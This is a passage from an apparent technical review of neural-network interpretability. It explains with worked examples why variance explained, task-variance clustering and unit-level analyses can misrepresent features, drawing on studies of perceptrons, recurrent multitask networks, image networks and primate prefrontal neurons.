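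A linear feature explains all the variance of a unit that copies it (R² = 1). Adding a unit that copies a third random bit, E, brings the layer's total variance to 3/16 + 3/16 + 4/16 = 10/16. E, the easy feature, explains 4/10 of this total, twice as much as XOR, the hard feature, which explains 2/10. The four patterns of X and Y together explain 6/10, more than E does.

### Different solutions and more bits

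Units other than OR and AND can also compute XOR. *Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”*, which accompanies a 2020 paper by Hermann and Lampinen, compares OR and AND with a second pair of units. One responds only when X is 1 and Y is 0, and the other only when X is 0 and Y is 1. XOR is the sum of these two units, and it again explains a third of each unit's variance.

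But the two solutions arrange the inputs very differently. The inputs 01 and 10 produce identical activations with OR and AND, while 00 and 11 do with the second pair. Across all pairs of inputs, the distances between activation patterns in one solution have a correlation of −0.8 with those in the other, according to the supplement. Lampinen and colleagues point out that no function can fully convert one solution into the other, because each discards information that the other keeps. By contrast, the natural ways of representing a linear feature differ only by a linear transformation.

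With four bits, as in the hard feature of the 2024 experiment, the fraction can fall much further. Suppose four units compare the sum of the bits with thresholds, so that t₁ is 1 when the sum is at least 1, t₂ is 1 when it is at least 2, and so on. The parity is t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − t₄. The same calculation as before gives the units R² values of 1/15, 9/55, 9/55 and 1/15, and the layer's R² is 1/7, or about 14%. If the layer instead has eight units, one for each pattern with an odd number of 1s, the parity is their sum and the layer's R² is only 1/15, or about 7%. Every unit in both layers contributes only to the parity.

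A perfectly computed feature can have a low R², as these numbers show, but it doesn't have to. The network in the experiment had four hidden layers, so a unit in the last one could have computed the parity outright and had an R² of 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the intermediate steps account for the gap.

### Training the hard feature first

The network also learned the easy feature almost at once, which gave that feature a head start. To separate the effects of learning order and complexity, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until its accuracy converged, and only then added the other. Training the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after the network began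 learning the easy one.

The researchers then regressed the whole layer on a one-hot code of the hard feature's input patterns, as they did for single units. This regression captures ORs, ANDs, thresholds and any other intermediate step that uses only the relevant bits. The easy feature has no intermediate steps to add. The researchers ran the comparison on several hard features, from a simple AND to parity.

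| Training | Easy feature against hard feature | Easy feature against all of the hard feature's input patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy far ahead | Easy still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Easy ahead by less | No gap, or the hard inputs slightly ahead |

The two changes together removed the gap, though neither was enough alone. In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues explained that the variety of possible solutions matters because a feature the network can compute in several ways tends to have its variance spread over more dimensions of the layer, with less of that variance following the feature itself.

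The last column of the table is harder to interpret than the first, because the pattern regression can count too much variance or too little. It counts variance from the four bits even when the network doesn't use it to compute the parity. Even in untrained networks, the hard feature's input patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did. The regression also misses any unit that combines the four bits with noise inputs. The result shows that the layer has enough variance from the hard inputs to match the easy feature, but not how much of that variance the network uses to compute the parity.

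### Rare features, deeper networks and more outputs

Besides complexity and learning order, how often a feature occurs affects how much variance it explains. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind had the value 1 on half of the inputs, and the other on a tenth. Over 32 training runs, the rare features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty, although the networks again learned all four perfectly. The researchers suggest that a common feature in effect receives more updates, so the network learns it earlier.

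Some of this difference would appear even if learning treated both features alike. A feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.09 for p = 0.1. If one unit copies the p = 0.5 feature and another copies the p = 0.1 feature on the same scale, the second unit has 36% of the first one's variance. To isolate an effect of learning, one would need to measure the distance between the average activations at 0 and at 1 for each feature, and compare those distances. They don't depend on how often each feature is 1.

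Deeper networks tended to have larger gaps, while layer width had little effect. The gap also grew when training began from smaller random weights. Replacing the leaky rectifier with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, reduced the gap slightly.

The variance a feature explained also depended on the other features in the task. The researchers trained networks on 128 datasets, each with four features drawn from five levels of difficulty. When a dataset had more linear features, all the other features explained less variance, and when it had more hard features, the simpler ones explained more. Features of intermediate difficulty, such as XOR, raised the variance explained by simpler features and lowered it for features that were equally or more complex.

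However, this experiment fixed the number of features at four, so each additional hard feature replaced an easier one. The remaining easy features may have gained a larger share of the variance simply because fewer other features took large shares. The training sets were also too small for the networks to learn the hardest feature reliably unless the other three were linear, so some of its low variance may reflect poor learning.

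### Where the gap closes or reverses

The easy feature does not always explain more variance than the hard one. Dropout, which sets a random selection of activations to zero at every training step so that the network cannot depend on any single unit, can remove or reverse the gap. Its effect depends on the optimiser, the rule for turning errors into weight updates. Without dropout, every optimiser that Lampinen and colleagues tried left a large gap. With dropout, plain gradient descent and a variant called AdaGrad still left a large gap. With Adam, one of the most common optimisers, which adapts the step size for each weight, a moderate dropout rate gave the hard feature a slight advantage. The gap also disappeared or reversed with several other optimisers at moderate or high dropout rates.

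This reversal happened only at the end of training. When the networks reached 90–95% accuracy on the hard feature, the easy feature still explained more variance with every optimiser. The researchers expect large models to resemble this earlier stage, because developers usually train them on complex tasks and stop before they fully converge. Their own transformers kept a consistent ordering of features under dropout even above 99% accuracy. The 2025 paper summarises the biases as generally persisting under various optimisers and dropout, which is true of most of these results but omits the reversal.

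Image networks were a second exception. The researchers generated pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained two kinds of convolutional network to report all three properties. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. One kind also had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. Both kinds learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In the plain networks, colour explained the most variance in the final pooling layer, which averages activations over the image. In the residual networks, colour explained the most variance only briefly before shape did.

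Neither of the main explanations easily accounts for this result, because colour was both simpler and learned earlier. The researchers suggest that residual connections may strengthen features that combine information from a large area of the image. Residual connections alone are not enough, since adding them to the perceptrons trained on bits did not shift the balance between easy and hard features.

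In follow-up experiments on the residual networks, the advantage for shape shrank when the networks had to report only two categories of each property instead of ten. When the researchers also added two distractor objects, which the networks had to ignore, colour and texture explained more variance than shape. In a separate task, the networks reported the properties of one object and whether two others matched. In both kinds of network, the single object's properties explained more variance than the harder judgements of same or different. These differences had nearly disappeared by the penultimate layer.

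The third exception comes from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The ones in this study had an encoder, which processes the input sequence, and a decoder, which produces the answers one after another. In one task the inputs were strings of nested brackets. Just before the decoder's output, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance, as expected of the simplest feature. In the encoder's last layer, the maximum nesting depth explained the most, and this feature depends on the structure of the whole string. In another task the inputs were English sentences from a small grammar, and a structural feature, the type of sentence, again explained most of the encoder's variance.

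In the decoder, the identity of a noun explained far more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of possible answers for identity. Geometry alone would make a feature with more possible values explain more variance. If the average activation patterns for k equally likely values are all a distance d apart, they contribute a variance of d²(k − 1)/(2k), which is 0.25d² for two values and 0.45d² for ten. Features that the decoder reported earlier also generally explained more variance. These comparisons are between different sets of activations, because the researchers measured each feature at the point where the decoder reported it, whereas the features in the perceptrons shared one layer.

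### When the hard feature is missing

In the experiments on bits, the hard feature explained little of the layer's variance but was still present. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a case where the hard feature largely disappeared from the layer. They used a perceptron with the same hidden-layer sizes but only one output. An easy, linear feature and a hard XOR feature both predicted the label. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature did, from 50% to 100%.

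Tests on data where only one of the two features still predicted the label showed which feature a network relied on. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, networks relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one matched 90% of the time. This made their predictions less accurate than they could have been. The two features' errors were independent, so when the features disagreed, the odds in favour of the hard one were 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, which means it was right in about 69% of such cases.

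Probes recovered the hard feature reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, which confirmed that the feature was not merely faint. Nonlinear probes with 64 hidden units and more training data did little better than linear ones. A probe could still recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, but the XOR of the bits was hard to recover.

How the networks learn the two features may explain why the hard one accounts for so little variance. In one set of runs, the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time. Before training, a probe could recover the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but the hard one only at chance. The networks learned the easy feature first and relied on it less as they learned the hard one, but they never stopped using it entirely.

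The 2020 and 2024 results differ because the networks' outputs required different things. A network trained on one label has less to gain from learning the hard feature if it already uses the easy one, but a network with a separate output for each feature must learn both to reduce its error to zero. Hermann and Lampinen also trained two-output networks and compared them with single-output networks by correlating the distances between activation patterns. The two-output networks closely resembled networks that had learned to rely on the easy feature, so this similarity is weak evidence of whether a network has also learned the hard one.

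### Ten thousand directions in an image network

All of these networks were small and trained on artificial data. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet50, a residual network with 2,048 units in its penultimate layer. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They fitted 10,000 directions whose weighted sums approximately reproduce the layer's activations, and treated each direction as a feature.

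Nobody knows in advance which of these directions are easy to compute, so the researchers used the network's own layers as a yardstick. They tried to predict each direction's value linearly from the activations of earlier layers. If the value has a variance of 1, their complexity score is

complexity = 1 − average R² over the layers.

A direction that a linear regression can predict from every layer with an R² of 0.9 scores 0.1 for complexity. A direction that it can't predict at all from the first nine of ten layers, but predicts perfectly from the tenth, scores 0.9. Simple directions responded to things like sky, sea and lines, while the most complex ones responded to whiskers and insect legs.

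Complex directions tended to become decodable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and time of appearance, and to contribute less to the network's decisions. Fel and colleagues measured a direction's importance as the average size of its contribution to a category's score. After the first pass through the training data, importance was unrelated to complexity, but by the end the most important directions were mostly simple. But performance still fell noticeably as the researchers removed the most complex directions. They call these support features, which matter little individually but a great deal together.

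In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues cited this work as evidence of similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. Its findings agree with theirs on learning order and the value of weak features, but it measures something different. Importance depends on the output weights as well as the activations, and a direction scores higher simply because it appears in many images. The fitting procedure minimises the error in reproducing the activations, so it may miss a complex feature with very little variance. Lampinen and colleagues raise the same concern about sparse autoencoders.

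The ImageNet study also tested whether complex features use fewer units. For a direction d in a layer of n units, it calculates the Hoyer score,

(√n − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 for a direction that uses a single unit and 0 for one that uses all units equally. With 2,048 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them still scores about 0.8, so only values very close to 1 indicate a single-neuron code. Some directions did score near 1 and others were widely spread, but there was no clear relationship with complexity.

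This differs from the small networks, where harder features had sparser codes, but the two studies measured different things. The Hoyer score describes the weights of a fitted direction, while the 2024 sparsity score describes the coefficients of a probe. On a third measure, the ImageNet results do suggest that fewer units carry complex features. When Fel and colleagues masked random subsets of units, the remaining activations lost more of their similarity to complex directions than to simple ones. It is therefore still unclear, even within this one network, whether hard features concentrate in fewer neurons.

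### Whether to call it a bias

Lampinen and colleagues discuss an objection to calling the unequal shares of variance a bias. A bias is normally a departure from some correct value, and it is not obvious what the correct share for a feature would be. The unequal shares also arise from real differences in what the network computes, and they have real effects, such as changing how far one must shift the activations to change an answer. Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with this objection, but their main concern is the conclusions researchers draw. An analysis that treats variance as a measure of importance will give a biased picture of the network, whatever one calls the activations themselves.

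The experiments suggest separating the effect of the function being computed from the effect of learning order. The OR and AND units compute XOR correctly, and the R² of 1/3 follows from the definition of XOR. Such a layer isn't distorted, and any error lies in expecting the variance of a computation to match its result. However, two networks can give the same answers on new inputs and still divide their variance differently because one learned the hard feature first. That difference comes from the network's training history rather than the function it computes, and "bias" seems a reasonable word for it.

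The unequal shares can also affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of finished networks, using labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weakly predictive, but much more on the easy one when both were highly predictive.

The two changes that removed the gap required retraining the network in a different order and listing every input pattern relevant to the hard feature. Both changes depend on knowing the feature in advance, and the researchers consider them difficult or impossible to apply to a large language model or a brain.

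## A recurrent network trained on twenty tasks

All the measurements so far required knowing which features to look for. If a network performs many tasks, researchers can make a coarser measurement by splitting each unit's variance by task, without knowing what the unit encodes. Yang and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 with a single network that performed 20 tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) adapted it in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* to find out what the resulting groups of units do.

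A recurrent network feeds its units' activations back into the same units at the next time step, so it can retain information after an input has disappeared. This one had 256 recurrent units, each using the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the rectifier that never goes below zero. Its inputs were a signal for when to wait, stimuli in two channels called modalities, and a rule input that indicated the current task. Its output was a direction on a circle.

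The tasks resembled those that neuroscientists give to monkeys. In the Go task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task, it responds in the opposite direction. In the decision tasks, it receives two stimuli at once and responds in the direction of the stronger one. In some of these tasks, stimuli appear in both modalities and the network has to ignore one modality. Other tasks add a delay or require the network to judge whether two successive stimuli match. Training mixed all 20 tasks together, and the network learned to perform them all well.

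### Task variance and the clusters

To measure a unit's involvement in task A, Yang and colleagues ran the trained network on many different stimuli with its internal noise switched off. At each time point they calculated the variance of the unit's activation across stimuli, and then they averaged over time:

TVᵢ(A) = average over times t of Var(activation of unit i at time t).

A unit's task variance measures how much the unit responds to differences between stimuli, but not which differences. If a unit's activity depends only on time or on which task the network is performing, its task variance is zero, even if the unit is necessary to the network.

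Each unit now has a profile of 20 task variances. Yang and colleagues divided each profile by its largest value, so that every unit peaked at 1, and left out units whose task variances summed to less than 0.001. They then grouped the units with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into k clusters by keeping each item close to its cluster's average. To choose k, they tried every value from 2 to 30 and kept the one with the best silhouette score. A unit's silhouette score is

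1 − (average distance to its own cluster) / (average distance to the nearest other cluster),

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over units.

The method found about 15 clusters. The researchers silenced each cluster in turn by setting its units' outgoing weights to zero, and measured performance on all 20 tasks. One cluster specialised in the Anti tasks, and two others in decisions about the first and the second modality. Another was active both in ordinary decisions and in decisions that compare stimuli across a delay. The network had therefore developed units for processes that several tasks share, instead of a separate set for each task.

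For a closer comparison of two tasks, Yang and colleagues defined the fractional task variance:

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)) / (TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B)).

A unit's fractional task variance (FTV) is +1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with an FTV of 0.8 has 90% of its combined variance in task A.

The distribution of FTV across units differed greatly between pairs of tasks. For Anti and a simple decision task, the distribution had a peak at each end and few units between them, so the two tasks used almost separate populations. For the simple decision task and a version with a distracting second modality, it had one broad peak around zero. For two decision tasks that required ignoring opposite modalities, it had three peaks, one at each end and one in the middle.

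Silencing units confirmed the three groups behind those peaks. Without the units specific to one of the two tasks, the network failed at that task but still performed the other decision tasks. Without the shared units, it did worse on every decision task. The connections also suggested a mechanism, since the two specific groups inhibited each other and the rule input for each task suppressed the group specific to the other task.

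### What dividing by the peak hides

Normalising each profile gives a unit with very little variance the same weight as one with a lot. Suppose one unit has a variance of 10 in task A and 1 in task B, while another has 0.01 and 0.001. Both have the profile (1, 0.1) and an FTV of 0.82, so the clustering treats them as identical. The second unit also passes the cut-off of 0.001, even though it has a thousandth of the first one's variance.

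Suppose a layer contains the first unit and nine quiet units that favour task B, each with a variance of 0.001 in task A and 0.01 in task B. A plot of FTV would show nine of the ten units favouring B, with an average of −0.65. But the variances summed over the layer are 10.009 for A and 1.09 for B, which gives an FTV of +0.80. The layer's FTV is the average of the units' FTV values, weighted by their combined variance in the two tasks. The layer's R² is a weighted average of the same kind.

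Normalising helps show features like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' network, which had little variance but was essential to one of the outputs. A map weighted by variance would almost have hidden it. However, normalising does not help when a unit carries a faint signal for one task but varies strongly in another. The clustering would probably put such a unit in the wrong group, as it would the earlier unit 4E + H.

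Driscoll and colleagues defend variance as a guide to a unit's contribution on the grounds that their training penalised activity, so any activity that serves no purpose increases the loss. This is a reason to think large variance is useful, but small variance can still matter because the same penalty also keeps useful signals as small as the task allows.

### Separate groups or cuts through a continuum

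K-means divides any set of units into clusters, even if there are no gaps between them. If the units' profiles are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette score of about 0.63, although there are no groups. Because the search starts at k = 2, the method always returns at least two clusters, even for a network that has none.

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function affected the number of clusters most. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or rectified linear units had over five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh had two. Two is the fewest the method can return, so these networks may have no real clusters. The results for tanh and rectified tanh also come from only one kind of network, whose units have learned gates that control how much of their state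 to update. None of the simpler recurrent networks with these two activation functions learned all 20 tasks.

As a control, the researchers rotated the network's activity by a random matrix and recalculated FTV. The resulting distributions clearly differed from the originals, so the units in the softplus network are not interchangeable with random directions. Specialised units could still vary continuously, however. The two peaks for Anti and the simple decision task are better evidence of separate groups, at least for that pair.

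Neuroscientists have debated the same question about real neurons. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes populations without cell categories, in which each neuron combines the task's variables using its own relative weights, and cites Raposo and colleagues for this view.

A nearest-neighbour test can check for categories without choosing a number of clusters:

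1. Regress each neuron's activity on the task variables and treat its list of coefficients as an arrow.
2. Measure the angle between each arrow and the one closest to it in direction, and average these angles over the neurons.
3. Simulate many populations of the same size by drawing arrows from a single Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the data, and calculate the same average for each.
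4. If the real average is smaller than in almost all of the simulations, the neurons are more clustered than a continuous population would be.

With two variables and 100 arrows in random directions, each arrow's nearest neighbour is 1.8° away on average. If the arrows form four equal bunches, each 10° wide, the average falls to about 0.2°. Matching the covariance in the simulations is important because correlated variables bring the arrows closer together even without categories.

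A significant result shows only that the population differs from a single Gaussian distribution. An unusually large number of pure neurons could produce that result even if the population also included every degree of mixing. The test may also miss real groups when there are few neurons. Because task variances are never negative, the test requires either a different simulated population or signed regression coefficients in place of the variances.

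### Mixed selectivity in monkeys

Task variance resembles an older practice in monkey research of running a separate analysis of variance on each recorded neuron. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, for example, uses one with three attention conditions and five memory conditions. Researchers can then label each neuron by its significant main effects and interactions.

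The review credits the term mixed selectivity to a 2013 paper by Rigotti and colleagues, who used it for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) summarises the earlier finding that these neurons' responses often depend on nonlinear combinations of task variables. This is a sign that the population's activity occupies many dimensions and can help with complex tasks.

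An example with two variables, E and H, that each take two values shows why nonlinearity matters. If every unit is a weighted sum of E and H, such as 2E + H, the four average activity patterns lie in a plane, and no weighted sum of the units equals XOR. A unit like max(0, E + H) adds an interaction between E and H, which moves the patterns out of the plane. A weighted sum of the units can then separate the four patterns into any two groups, including the two that XOR defines.

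Counting significant interactions has a weakness similar to normalising by the peak, because a very small interaction counts as much as a large one. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulated networks of 1,000 units in which training does not change the recurrent connections. Across 30 simulations, 99.9% of the units had a significant interaction between two task variables. A high proportion of mixed units is therefore weak evidence that learning produced the mixing.

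The brain data are less uniform. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded only to number or only to the decision, while others had mixed responses. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions. Lindsay and colleagues found that models in which neurons receive fixed random inputs only partly explained the selectivity of real neurons.

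Yang and colleagues also measured FTV in recordings from monkeys that performed two decision tasks with different relevant modalities. The distribution had a single broad hump, whereas their main network's had three peaks. It looked more like that of networks that learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects connections important for earlier tasks. This suggests that training history affects how specialised units become. However, noise in the recordings adds variance to both tasks and moves FTV towards zero, so part of the hump may come from the measurement, even though the researchers had merged 36 task conditions into four to limit the noise.

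### Dividing the variance before choosing directions

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, dPCA, that avoids assigning neurons to categories. dPCA first divides the population's variance among the task variables, as an analysis of variance does, and then looks for directions that capture each part.

Let X be a table of the units' average activations, with one row for each unit and one column for each condition, after subtracting each unit's mean. The method splits X into parts, such as X_E, which depends only on E, and X_H, which depends only on H. For each part it looks for two sets of weights, a decoder D and an encoder F, that minimise

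‖X_E − F D X‖².

The decoder combines the units' activations into a few components, and the encoder uses them to reconstruct the part of the activity due to E. Ordinary principal component analysis reconstructs all of X and ignores the task labels. *Working memory control dynamics follow principles of spatial computing* explains that separate encoding and decoding weights give dPCA more flexibility.

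In the three-unit layer from the beginning, the part due to E is (3, 2, 0) times E, and the part due to H is (0, 1, 1) times H. A decoder for H has to cancel E, and the one with the smallest weights is

(−6h₁ + 9h₂ + 13h₃)/22 = H.

It uses all three units, including h₁, which contains no H. Ordinary principal component analysis nearly separates E from H in this example because E is much stronger, but 3% of the variance of each of the first two components still comes from the other variable.

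The encoding directions (3, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are not orthogonal. dPCA components in general need not be, so *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* describes an extra step that makes them orthogonal before further analysis. This step removed any overlap with the goal component from the position components, so overlapping activity counted towards the goal. Choosing which component keeps the overlap is like choosing which of two correlated features enters a regression first.

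dPCA can assign components only to variables the experimenter has labelled. It also cannot show whether single neurons form categories, since its directions can be equally clear in a clustered population and a fully mixed one.

### Shared dynamical motifs

A cluster of units shows which tasks use the same part of a network, but not what that part does. Driscoll and colleagues studied networks trained on 15 similar tasks and calculated each unit's variance separately for the stimulus, memory and response periods. They chose these periods because each change of input alters how the network's activity evolves.

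They then looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. During memory periods, the network stored a direction as a position on a ring of fixed points, and tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring. Tasks that required remembering only one of two categories shared a pair of fixed points instead. To check whether two tasks shared a structure, the researchers gradually changed the rule input from one task's setting to the other's and tracked the fixed points. They call these reusable patterns of activity dynamical motifs.

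The motifs explain why silencing a cluster affects particular tasks. One cluster's activity varied mainly during delayed responses, and silencing it impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Activity during the stimulus period hardly changed, but in the response period the ring no longer rotated into the directions that drive the output.

Networks could also reuse motifs to learn a new task. A network trained on two tasks, one with an opposite response and one with a memory delay, learned a task with both features when the researchers trained only its new rule input. It learned about as quickly and as well as a network trained beforehand on all 14 other tasks. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

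The boundaries between clusters remained uncertain. Driscoll and colleagues arranged units in a tree whose broad groups split into narrower ones, and they describe the threshold for cutting the tree into clusters as arbitrary. In two of their six silencing experiments, they combined neighbouring clusters to target one motif. This supports a nested organisation more than a fixed number of unit types.

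They also proposed an explanation for why the activation function matters. Motifs that might interfere with one another need orthogonal directions. If activations cannot be negative, two activity patterns are orthogonal only when no unit is active in both, because every term in their dot product is zero or positive. Tanh activations can be negative, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both use both units. Penalising activity then favours separate units in non-negative networks but not in tanh networks.

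The two studies disagree about rectified tanh, which is non-negative but levels off at 1. Yang and colleagues found few clusters with it and concluded that functions that don't level off encourage clustering. Driscoll and colleagues report that non-negative functions gave sparse variance profiles, which suggests that the sign of the activations is the cause. Driscoll and colleagues measured sparsity instead of counting clusters and used a different activity penalty, so the results may be compatible, but the cause remains unsettled.

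### Clusters of units, weights and subspaces

The evidence from more recent networks is mixed. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies nearly the same clustering method to networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units that perform five choice tasks. Every network had a cluster of units active in all five tasks and clusters that specialised in one or two. In a representative network, the best number of clusters was three for excitatory units and two for inhibitory ones. Two was again the minimum possible, so the inhibitory result is weak evidence of real groups.

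Specialisation can also appear in the connections. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained on five arithmetic rules, such as a + b and a². The researchers silenced one weight at a time to find which weights mattered for each rule, then silenced all but the weights that mattered for a chosen rule. The network kept much of its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others. One unit can have weights in several of these groups, so a search for specialised units could miss the groups.

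In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) make the most direct challenge to relying on unit clusters. They trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the cognitive tasks and tried to separate Anti from a simple decision task. Measured by FTV, 74% of the softplus units specialised in one of the two tasks, but only 30% of the tanh units did.

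They then looked for parts of each network that they could remove to damage one task and spare the other. One method selected units by FTV. Other methods learned a transformation of the activity, set some of the new coordinates to zero at every time step, and transformed the result back. Their score rewards selective damage in both directions and penalises damage to the wrong task.

| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
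|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Coordinates after a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Coordinates after a more general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so choosing units by FTV does not fully explain the failure. Saha and colleagues conclude that the tanh network has separate parts that don't line up with its units, as Driscoll and colleagues had suggested from correlations between task periods. The experiment is stronger evidence than those correlations because it tests the effect on performance. But it covers only one pair of tasks, chosen because they have little in common. Even the best tanh score is below the softplus score, so the tanh network may separate the two tasks less completely, as well as along different directions.

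## Rotating or rescaling the units without changing the network's output

A layer's units are one set of axes for describing its activity, and a network can often produce the same outputs with a different set. Changing the axes changes how much variance each unit has and sometimes which features that unit represents.

### Turning two axes of the three-unit layer

The layer from the beginning has h₁ = 3E, h₂ = 2E + H and h₃ = H. Rotating the axes of h₂ and h₃ by 45 degrees replaces these two units with

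u = (h₂ + h₃)/√2 = √2(E + H),
v = (h₂ − h₃)/√2 = √2E.

The unit that carried only H is gone. Two units now carry only E, and the third carries both features equally.

The rotation doesn't change the layer's totals, because it preserves lengths. The total variance is a mean squared distance, and a feature's raw explained variance is the squared length of its pattern of activations. The variances of u and v are 4 and 2, which add up to 6, as 5 and 1 did. The pattern for E was (3, 2, 0) and is now (3, √2, √2), so E still explains a raw variance of 13, now split as 9, 2 and 2. H still explains 2, all of it in u.

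An output that used h₃ to compute H can compute it as (u − v)/√2 instead. In general, rotating the activations and the next layer's weights together leaves every weighted sum unchanged.

Depending on the rotation, the highest-variance unit in this layer can carry anywhere from 33% to 89% of the total variance. One rotation gives all three units a variance of 5. Another lines the units up with the principal components, which gives them variances of about 13.35, 1.65 and 0, and no rotation can give a unit more than 13.35.

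*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) tests this freedom in a small network with 16 rectified hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points. Rotating the hidden activations moved them by a mean squared distance of up to 28.9, but adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate kept the output the same to within rounding error. Without that adjustment, the rotation changed the output by as much as 25.5.

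### Rotations that a rectifier blocks

The next layer can undo a rotation applied after the rectifier because it begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. However, rectified units may be unable to produce the rotated activations, which are often negative, because a rectifier never outputs negative values. To get a different set of rectified units, one would have to rotate the sums before applying the rectifier.

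Without a nonlinearity, the order makes no difference. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. For any rotation O,

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x,

so a unit in the middle could carry almost any feature without affecting the output.

This equation no longer holds when the units pass through a rectifier. Suppose two units receive the sums (1, 3) on one input and (0, 4) on another. The rectifier leaves both pairs unchanged, so later layers receive different values for the two inputs. Rotating the pairs by 45 degrees counterclockwise before the rectifier turns them into about (−1.41, 2.83) and (−2.83, 2.83). The rectifier then turns both into (0, 2.83), and no later weights can recover the difference.

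Brown and colleagues tested how much rotation harms a trained convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to one layer's sums before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, then did the same to each following layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights.

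Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis when the architecture or the training treats it differently from other sets. A rectifier acts on each unit separately, so it privileges the units' axes. Brown and colleagues take the term from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which treats features as directions in a layer's activity. A privileged basis may make features line up with units, but it doesn't always, as the mixed units in Lampinen and colleagues' perceptron show.

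### Multiplying one unit by ten

Rectifiers allow another change that affects variance even more. For any positive number c,

max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z).

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c on every input. Dividing its outgoing weights by c restores the network's original output.

Multiplying h₃ by 10 gives it a variance of 100. The layer's total variance rises from 15 to 114, of which H explains 1 + 100 = 101. H's share rises from 2/15 (13%) to 101/114 (89%), although the next layer receives the same information.

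| Layer | Variance explained by E | Variance explained by H | Unweighted mean R² for E | Unweighted mean R² for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| h₂ and h₃ rotated | 87% | 13% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| h₃ multiplied by 10 | 11% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Rotating the units changes their individual R² values but not the layer's R², which is the average of those values weighted by each unit's variance. Rescaling the units changes the weights, so it can change the layer's R² even though each unit's R² stays the same. Neither the layer's R² nor the unweighted average across units is therefore a property of the function the network computes.

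The layer's R² is a weighted average of its units' R² values, so rescaling can only move it between the lowest and the highest of them. In the three-unit layer these are 0 and 1, and rescaling can bring H's share arbitrarily close to either. If a layer's best unit for the hard feature has an R² of 0.2, no rescaling can bring the layer's R² for that feature above 0.2. Lampinen and colleagues' leaky rectifiers can be rescaled in the same way, so enlarging the units with the highest R² for the hard feature could raise its share above 5%, but not above the highest R² of any single unit.

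Softplus and tanh don't have this property. For example, tanh(2z) levels off at 1, while 2 tanh(z) levels off at 2. Units with these functions can still be reordered without changing the network's output, and a tanh unit's sign can also be reversed, but neither change affects how variance is distributed.

### How training settles the scale

Batch normalisation standardises each unit over a batch of inputs, then multiplies it by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. If this happens just before a rectifier, multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 has no effect, because the standardisation divides the 10 out. But the unit can still be rescaled without changing the network's output, by multiplying the gain and the constant by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10. Batch normalisation would prevent this only if the gain were fixed.

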